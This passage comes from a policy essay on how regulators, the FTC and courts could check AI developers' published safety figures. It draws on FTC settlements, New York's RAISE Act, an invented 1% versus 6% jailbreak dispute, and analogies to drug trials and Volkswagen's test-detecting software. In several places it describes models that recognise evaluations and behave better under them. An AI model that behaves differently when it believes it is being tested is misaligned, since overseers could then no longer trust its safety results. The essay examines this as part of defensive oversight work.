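A court could decide what the sentence in the framework meant, since judges routinely interpret ambiguous documents. The claim about autonomy would be harder to settle. OpenAI had no direct test of long-range autonomy, so a judge would have to consider whether the proxies and the experts' opinions were a reasonable basis for the company's conclusion. The judge could find that basis reasonable without finding that the model lacked the ability. The allegation also shows why developers might respond to SB 53 by writing vaguer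 frameworks, which are harder to violate.

### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody could bring a case under it in 2026. Like SB 53, it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

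The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to replicate them, which would have been especially useful when results were disputed. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to California's, which relies on published frameworks and summaries. Outsiders can learn from a summary what a developer concluded, but they usually can't repeat the test from it.

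No federal statute requires developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, and the testing framework under President Trump's June 2026 order is voluntary. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so developers must still comply with SB 53 unless Congress or a court overrides it. Bills in Congress would give federal officials more power. One from September 2026 would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

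### Evidence before the claim

Consumer protection law is much older than any AI statute and covers developers of every size. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do.

Since the 1970s the FTC has also required companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. If a company advertises that "tests prove" its claim, it must already have tests of the kind the advertisement implies. Otherwise, how much evidence it needs depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would consider enough. A company that advertises a 96% refusal rate but doesn't test the model until a month later has broken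 the rule, even if the test result is 96%.

Under this rule, the FTC does not have to prove the correct figure when a number is disputed. It can ask the company what evidence it had when it made the claim. During an investigation, the FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony, and can ask a federal court to enforce the demand if the company refuses. If the commissioners vote to bring a case, the company can agree to an order or contest the charge. In an administrative case, a judge within the agency hears the evidence first, the commissioners review the decision, and the company can then appeal to a federal court.

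### Workado's 98%

Workado sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In its 2025 complaint, the FTC cited independent testing that found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose text, little better than guessing.

The FTC alleged that the underlying model's developers had trained or tuned it to classify academic writing effectively, while Workado told customers that the training material was much broader and included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The choice of test text could therefore explain much of the gap. If the tool were right 98% of the time on academic writing and 53% of the time on everything else, it would score 75.5% on a test set with equal amounts of each, and a tester could get almost any figure between 53% and 98% by changing the mixture.

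The FTC had to decide whether Workado had adequate evidence for what its customers would understand by "98%". Those checking blog posts or school essays would expect the figure to apply to those texts, so a good result on academic papers would not have been enough. This was a simpler question than how accurate the product was on each type of text, which a scientist would want to know.

Workado agreed to an order, which the FTC made final in August 2025. The company may not make claims about the effectiveness of AI-detection tools unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, and it must keep that evidence. It also had to notify customers of the order and report its compliance to the FTC. It paid no fine, but each violation of the order could cost it more than $50,000.

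The order did not set a standard test for AI detectors or establish 53% as the official accuracy of Workado's detector. Because it came from a settlement, no judge examined how the independent testers had chosen their texts. That probably made no difference to the outcome with a gap of 45 percentage points, but it would matter a great deal in a dispute over whether accuracy was 96% or 92%.

### Pieces Technologies and the meaning of a rate

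Texas reached a similar settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated under the Texas law against deceptive trade practices and alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied breaking the law and said it had reported its rate correctly.

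If the rate is the share of summaries with a severe error, and the summaries are independent, then to be 95% confident that it is below one in 100,000, a tester would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. The checkers would also have to notice every severe error, and doctors could disagree about which errors are severe. A hospital could not evaluate the figure without knowing what Pieces had counted and how.

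Pieces paid no penalty under the settlement, but for five years, whenever it advertises a measurement of its AI's output, it must explain what the measurement means and how the company calculated it. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products.

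Paxton did not publish a corrected rate, and Pieces never accepted that the original was wrong, so the dispute over the number remained unresolved. But hospitals shown such a figure later could at least find out what it meant. A comparable order for a safety number would require the developer to publish its definition of a harmful answer, the number of attempts, and the scoring method. The STREAM reporting standard already calls for most of these.

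### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began examining the largest developers in the summer of 2026. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Opening an inquiry does not mean the agency has accused a company of wrongdoing, and many inquiries end without a case.

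A refusal rate deep in a system card looks more like a research result than a sales claim, so a developer could argue that few customers read it and that it did not affect what they bought. The FTC would have to overcome this objection, which did not arise with Workado because its 98% figure was plainly a sales claim. The argument would be weaker if the developer had repeated the number in a launch announcement or given it to business customers who had asked about safety.

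The reasonable-basis rule could also apply to a broad statement with no numbers, such as "our safeguards reliably prevent misuse". The FTC could then ask for every test the developer had run on those safeguards, including unpublished ones. No registry currently lists unpublished tests, so a compulsory demand may be the only way for outsiders to learn about them.

### When a court has to choose between experts

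These bodies usually act after the claim has influenced people's decisions. The FTC's order against Workado became final about four months after it was announced, and the investigation came before that. A leading laboratory releases two models in that time on average, so a ruling would often concern a model that most customers had stopped using, although it could still affect how the developer described the next one.

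A contested case would come closer to deciding which measurement is right, because each side would bring its own expert. In US federal courts, the judge first decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough to consider. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges can ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it makes errors, whether standards govern its use, and how widely the field accepts it. A refusal rate from an AI grader with no measured error rate would be open to challenge on several of these points. California would probably bring a case under SB 53 in state court, and state courts have their own rules on expert evidence.

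Two conflicting results can both pass this test. In the refusal example, the developer's expert could show that 96% was correct for single requests, and the laboratory's expert could show that 80% was correct for attackers who try ten times. A court would then ask which figure the developer's statement had led people to expect. If the developer had clearly specified "single requests" in the statement, it could win even if no one had shown that its safeguards were adequate.

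Federal judges can also appoint a neutral expert, though they rarely do. A neutral expert might suit a technical dispute better than two experts paid by the parties. The expert would need the tested checkpoint and the original records, which the developer may have deleted by the time of a trial unless a law or court order required it to keep them.

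## What regulators could require before a safety number counts

To keep evidence from disappearing before a dispute reaches court, regulators could specify what must accompany a safety number and disregard numbers that lack it. A developer could still publish a number they disregard, but could not use it to justify a release or support a legally required risk assessment.

New York's original RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, came close to adopting part of this by requiring developers to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated. According to the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), developers had to keep the records while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. However, they had to make the records only "as and when reasonably possible", and the law did not require anyone to repeat a test. It also banned the release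 of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

In March 2026 an amendment replaced the whole article. The new text from the New York State Senate contains neither the ban nor the duty to keep replicable records. Developers must still keep for five years anything they redact from a published document, but that would not cover a transcript that was never in such a document. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amendment also dropped an annual outside audit, though AGORA's copy of the December text mentions only an annual review by the developer.

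The state's new AI office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", so it might be able to restore the record-keeping duty without a new law. Developers would presumably object that the legislature removed the duty on purpose.

### A graded standard

How much evidence a regulator should ask for depends on what the number is for. If a company wrongly claims that its chatbot rarely insults people, the consequences are minor. The stakes are higher when a number supports a release decision, meaning that the developer uses it to release a model, widen access, remove a safeguard or place the model below a danger threshold.

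| Requirement | Low-stakes claim | Release decision | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and threshold fixed in advance | Dated plan, which can be private | Plan filed with the regulator, which can ask for changes | Existing proposals |
| Exact system and harness | Stated | Stated, with results with and without safeguards | Existing proposals |
| Uncertainty | Interval and judge's error rates | The whole interval must clear the threshold | Existing; the pass rule is new |
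| Full records | Transcripts and scores | Also the checkpoint and abandoned runs | Existing; the grading is new |
| Re-run by an unaffiliated party | Random sample of claims | Every test that decided the release | Existing; the coverage is new |
| Independent test | Not required | Required for claims about safeguards | Existing; the duty is new |
| Deadline to answer adverse findings | 60 days | 14 days | New |
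| Published resolution | Short note beside the number | Cause, corrected number and remaining disagreement | Partly new |

The combination is a synthesis, and so are the items marked as new. They need testing before anyone writes them into law.

STREAM and medical trial registries already rely on fixing the claim in advance. But if the plan stays private, a company could run the test first and register the plan afterwards. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for planning AI evaluations, points out that an overseer can prevent this by requiring even minor changes to the plan, because a company can't change a test it has already run. The regulator should therefore see the plan before a test that will decide whether a model is released. The threshold should also include a safety margin in case the developer fails to draw out the model's full ability, as *Model evals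 for dangerous capabilities* recommends.

OpenAI already asks outside evaluators to state which harness they used, and Bowen and colleagues want results with and without safeguards. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that developers also state and defend the assumptions behind their tests. One assumption behind an attack success rate might be that real attackers are no more persistent than the testers. A critic can then challenge that assumption without repeating the whole test.

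Vishwarupe and colleagues would ask authors to report the uncertainty of every numerical safety claim. A regulator could go further and accept a number only if its whole 95% interval is on the safe side of the threshold. If the threshold is a 2% attack success rate, 10 successes in 1,000 attempts (1%) would pass because the interval ends at about 1.8%. One success in 100 attempts is the same rate, but it would fail because its interval extends to about 5.4%. This rule would give developers a reason to run larger tests.

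The Frontier Model Forum says re-running an evaluation is most useful when the result is surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Developers rarely commit to re-runs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic's framework 50% on replication because it commits the company to publishing key materials but does not require outsiders to repeat the tests.

Outsiders who repeat a test without the developer's permission may break its terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examined the policies of seven major developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers. Some companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws. These policies may have improved since. The proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith. A regulator could require this promise before accepting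 any of a developer's numbers.

Claims about safeguards need an independent test as well as a re-run, because a re-run uses the same attacks and would miss the same weaknesses. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) would make hostile testing by several teams the default for all safety results, which would be hard to staff. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that checking the developer's own work may be enough for models far from a danger threshold, and that testing with different methods becomes more useful as a model approaches one.

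The deadline is there because most serious findings in the Belfer Center study had no documented company response. The study recommends formal mechanisms for response, remediation and verification, modelled on oversight of industries such as drugs, transport and finance. Fourteen days should be enough to compare settings and re-score stored answers. If the developer doesn't reply by then, the number stops counting. The critic's finding should meet the same requirements on system, uncertainty and records, or anyone could hold up a release with a careless test.

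### An invented dispute: 1% or 6%

Suppose a developer registers the claim that a novice seeking help with a chemical weapon succeeds in fewer than 2% of conversations. The developer reports 10 successes in 1,000 attempts, or 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. An unaffiliated laboratory then finds 30 successes in 500 attempts, or 6%, with an interval of about 4.2% to 8.4%. If the true rates were equal and the attempts independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a million.

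The regulator would order the checks from cheapest to most expensive, so that a simple explanation could end the dispute early.

| Check | Who does it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the independent attempts | Regulator's statistician | Every attempt used a different request |
| 2. Compare the tested systems | Neutral reviewer, using both sides' records | Same checkpoint and filters |
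| 3. Re-score every stored answer | Human graders who don't know which side produced it | Developer's test 2.2%, laboratory's test 5.4% |
| 4. Exchange harnesses | Each side makes 1,000 attempts with the other's; the same graders score them | Developer's harness 2.4%, laboratory's harness 5.6% |
| 5. Independent test | Another evaluator, using its own attacks | 9% |

The statistician starts with the number of independent attempts because the intervals depend on it. If both sides had sent each request ten times and got the same result every time, they would have only a tenth as many independent observations. Chance could then explain the gap, which stops being statistically significant once both samples shrink by a factor of more than about eight.

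The reviewer would next check whether the developer and the laboratory tested the same system. In this example, they did. If the developer had instead tested a checkpoint with all its filters on, while the laboratory tested the public product after an update, the developer would have to test the public version before making any claim about it.

Re-scoring raises the developer's count from 10 to 22, so its judge model must have missed at least 12 successes. The laboratory's count falls from 30 to 27. Chance would produce the remaining gap only about once in a thousand times, so the judges explain only part of the original gap.

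The two sides exchange harnesses and find that these explain the rest of the difference. The simulated attacker gives up after a refusal in the developer's harness but tries once more in the laboratory's. When both sides use the same harness, they get similar results. The laboratory's harness fits the registered claim better, because the claim was about novices and a novice can easily send a second message. The claim would fail even with the developer's harness, because the interval for 22 successes in 1,000 attempts is about 1.5% to 3.3%.

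The independent evaluator then finds an attack that a novice could plausibly use and that works 9% of the time. That rate becomes the relevant one for the safeguard claim. Combining the original results would have given 40 successes in 1,500 attempts, or 2.7%, which describes neither test and would have made the model look close to passing.

During the dispute, the developer may say that it measured 1% with its own harness if it prints the laboratory's 6% beside that figure, but it may not say that the model is below the threshold. The laboratory may report 6% under its own conditions, but should not say that the developer lied or that the true rate is 6% for every attacker.

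A developer that has not released the model has to wait or justify the release without the disputed claim, perhaps by blocking the whole subject for most users. If the model is already on the market, the regulator could plan for the higher figure and require tighter filters until the checks finish. A recall would make sense only if the possible harm were severe and filters could not reduce it enough.

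The first three checks need no new runs, so they could fit within the 14 days. The other two might take another month. The whole process would then take less than the two months that typically pass before a leading laboratory's next release. If the gap were still unexplained, other laboratories could join a proficiency test. Meanwhile, the published entry would show both numbers, with a note that neither yet supports a release.

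### Drug trials

The closest precedent for re-scoring is a dispute about the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. In 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined the results of 42 trials and found that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. A large trial sponsored by the drug's manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, found no overall increase in cardiovascular deaths and hospital stays. A reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) read the trial's case records and argued that the researchers had handled some cases in ways that favoured the drug.

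In 2010, the FDA restricted the drug and required the company to have independent experts reassess the trial's records. A team at Duke University did so and got almost the same result. The hazard ratio for cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke, where 1 means no difference between the treatments, was 0.93 in the original analysis and 0.95 in the new one. The FDA lifted most of the restrictions in late 2013.

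An AI regulator could copy several parts of this process. The FDA had access to individual patients' records, could order the reassessment and could limit use of the drug in the meantime. The reassessment also cleared the company of suspicion that it had scored the trial badly, so developers who report their results honestly might benefit from one too.

The comparison with drugs is weaker on timing. A drug stays the same for decades, so an answer after three years was still useful, whereas a three-year dispute about an AI model would last longer than the model stayed in use. But testers can repeat many AI tests within days, while repeating a trial that followed thousands of patients for years would take years. Regulators can also disagree after seeing similar evidence. European authorities suspended rosiglitazone in 2010, while the FDA kept it available under restrictions.

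### Crash tests

Euro NCAP, an independent European programme, has published standardised crash ratings since 1997. Carmakers complained that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it about five months later. The programme cannot stop anyone from selling a car, but it has influence because buyers care about the ratings.

One of its methods would suit AI tests with many separate items. To rate how well a car protects pedestrians, the manufacturer predicts a score for each of many points where a head might hit the bonnet or windscreen. Testers fire a dummy head at a random selection of those points and calculate

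correction factor = measured score ÷ predicted score

If the predictions for the tested points add up to 10 and the measurements add up to 8, the factor is 0.8. The testers multiply the manufacturer's predictions for the untested points by 0.8. Exaggerating therefore lowers the manufacturer's score across the whole grid, even though the testers check only part of it.

An AI regulator could correct a developer's benchmark scores in a similar way if errors were spread fairly evenly across the questions. The method would work badly for rare attacks, because a sample could easily miss the single prompt that defeats the safeguards. Attackers also look for the weakest part of a safeguard, and crash testers face no such opponent.

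### Volkswagen's diesel engines

US regulators certified Volkswagen's diesel cars based on laboratory emissions tests. Software in the cars detected the tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully activated the emission controls only during them. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements they had taken with portable instruments while driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, and a BMW mostly stayed within it.

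Another laboratory could have repeated the official test perfectly and confirmed the false figures. The road test exposed them because it used a different method under conditions the software did not recognise as a test. This is the main reason to require an independent test for release decisions.

Measurements alone did not end the dispute. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested updated cars and still found excess emissions. In September 2015, about 16 months after the researchers published their results, the company admitted the deception as regulators were threatening not to approve its diesels for the next year. An AI regulator would also need someone to test a developer's fix, and would have more leverage if it could delay the next release.

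The Volkswagen analogy fails in three ways. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software, and investigators could examine the code, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and inspecting the code would not show that it has. Outsiders could also borrow a car and measure its exhaust in normal use, while the records of how people use a hosted model belong to the developer. Finally, scientists agree on how to measure nitrogen oxides, but graders can disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

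### Cost, secrecy and scarce testers

Developers would object that these requirements take too much time and money, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that comprehensive replication takes substantial time and computing power. But the time and money needed vary widely between checks. Repeating all 12 runs in the simulated network Zero Energy would cost about $2,000 in model use, at the median cost UK AISI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra, while building the network took five months. Re-runs can therefore be routine where the test already exists, but regulators should require new independent tests only when a release depends on the answer.

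Delay is a more serious concern, because holding back a model also holds back its benefits, such as helping defenders find security flaws. Developers could reduce the delay by filing the plan early and giving the checker a near-final checkpoint, though the checker would then have to confirm that later changes had not affected the result.

Secrecy can make an exact re-run impossible, for example when the test reveals a dangerous technique or depends on infrastructure that the company can't safely share. But different checks need different access. Re-scoring needs transcripts, and a re-run needs query access to the checkpoint. Neither requires the model's weights to leave the company. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) worked with 39 experts, some from leading AI companies, to develop a matrix of access types and their risks. A regulator could use such a matrix to define the "appropriate"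 access that, as Charnock and colleagues note, the EU's code leaves undefined.

If a developer can't allow even confidential review, it has to narrow its claim. Some developers might stop submitting papers to conferences that enforced this rule. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that a laboratory's inability to allow such review is information about the claim, not a reason to exempt it. This is right for reassuring claims, but the rule shouldn't apply to warnings, because a government might have good reasons to act on secret evidence that a model is dangerous.

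The shortage of qualified testers limits how much a regulator can require. If five developers each released six models a year, and three tests decided each release, there would be 90 tests a year to re-run. At ten person-weeks each, the re-runs would occupy about 20 people full time. *Frontier AI Auditing* counted a few hundred specialists, so the re-runs look manageable, but independent tests could take several times as long. A regulator that required both a re-run and an independent test for every number would run out of testers and probably end up approving superficial work.

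### Companies and models that learn the test

Companies tend to improve whatever a regulator measures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, introduced a crash test in 2012 in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. In 2016, it tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had all earned good ratings on the driver's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating on that side too. The original test had made drivers safer, but its results were a much weaker guide to passenger safety.

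Developers could train a model to resist the attacks in a standard test while leaving it open to others. Independent testers can respond by choosing new attacks each time and keeping them private until the release. Carro and colleagues also suggest that developers specify in advance which tests they will use to track progress during development and which they will save for the final model. Outsiders can't easily verify that a developer hasn't used the reserved tests early, so someone else should hold the most important ones.

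The standard does not fully solve the problem of models that recognise tests, because such a model may behave just as well in a re-run or an independent test. Regulators can at least limit what a safety number is taken to show. It should count only as evidence of how the model behaves in tests, unless the developer has run experiments that change the model's belief about being tested.

A regulator could also require a developer to release a model to a small group of users first and provide evidence from their use before offering it to everyone. This would work best for detecting frequent problems, because a few weeks of monitoring might not include a single serious attempt to build a weapon.

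### Who has to prove what

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction object to evaluation regimes altogether. They argue that evaluators assume companies may continue until someone else proves a particular model dangerous. They think companies should have to prove that their work is safe, and that the attention evaluators receive makes it easier to put off laws that would require this.

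Current US law supports part of the complaint. New York's original law included a ban, but even then the attorney general would have had to prove that a model created an unreasonable risk, and the amendment removed the ban. Supporters of evaluation can reply that a law restricting dangerous models would need people who know how to test them, so building that expertise now makes such a law more practical, though it doesn't guarantee that legislators will pass one.

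US drug law shows how a government can move the burden of proof onto companies. Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could normally start selling the drug after 60 days if the FDA had not objected. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in many countries, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling them.

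"Accepted until refuted" and "unproven until replicated" are the equivalent defaults for safety numbers. A rough calculation can show when each makes sense. Let q be the chance that a claim is false, H the expected harm if people rely on the false claim until someone refutes it, s the share of false claims that replication would catch, and C the cost of replication, including delay. Accepting the claim at once has an expected cost of qH. Waiting for replication costs C + q(1 − s)H. Waiting is therefore better when

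q × s × H > C

Suppose 5% of claims are false and replication catches half of those. Waiting for replication is then worthwhile if the expected harm from relying on a false claim is more than 40 times the cost of replication. If replication cost $2 million, the expected harm would have to exceed $80 million. A claim about rude jokes would rarely meet that test, but a false claim about weapons would if it raised the chance of a $1 billion disaster by more than 8 percentage points. However, delaying a popular model could cost far more than $2 million, so whether waiting is worthwhile depends heavily on how quickly the checkers can work.

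The calculation supports treating claims used in release decisions as unproven until replicated, and accepting most other claims until they are refuted. Epistemic Norms proposes keeping all safety results provisional until they survive hostile scrutiny, because a false sense of security could be catastrophic. That argument is strong for claims about catastrophic risks but much weaker for everyday ones.

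A warning with proper records should start the 14-day clock even if nobody has replicated it. Otherwise, a developer could delay action by refusing the access that replication requires. An unreplicated reassurance should not be enough to release a model.

Even this would not fully answer the critics, because the standard applies only when a developer makes a claim. A company could avoid it by publishing fewer numbers or by replacing a figure such as "below 2%" with a vague statement such as "we take misuse seriously". To put the burden of proof on developers, a law would also have to require a specific, testable safety claim before each release and treat a missing claim as a failed one. Even then, passing would show only that a model met the conditions of its claim, which might not cover the danger that matters most.
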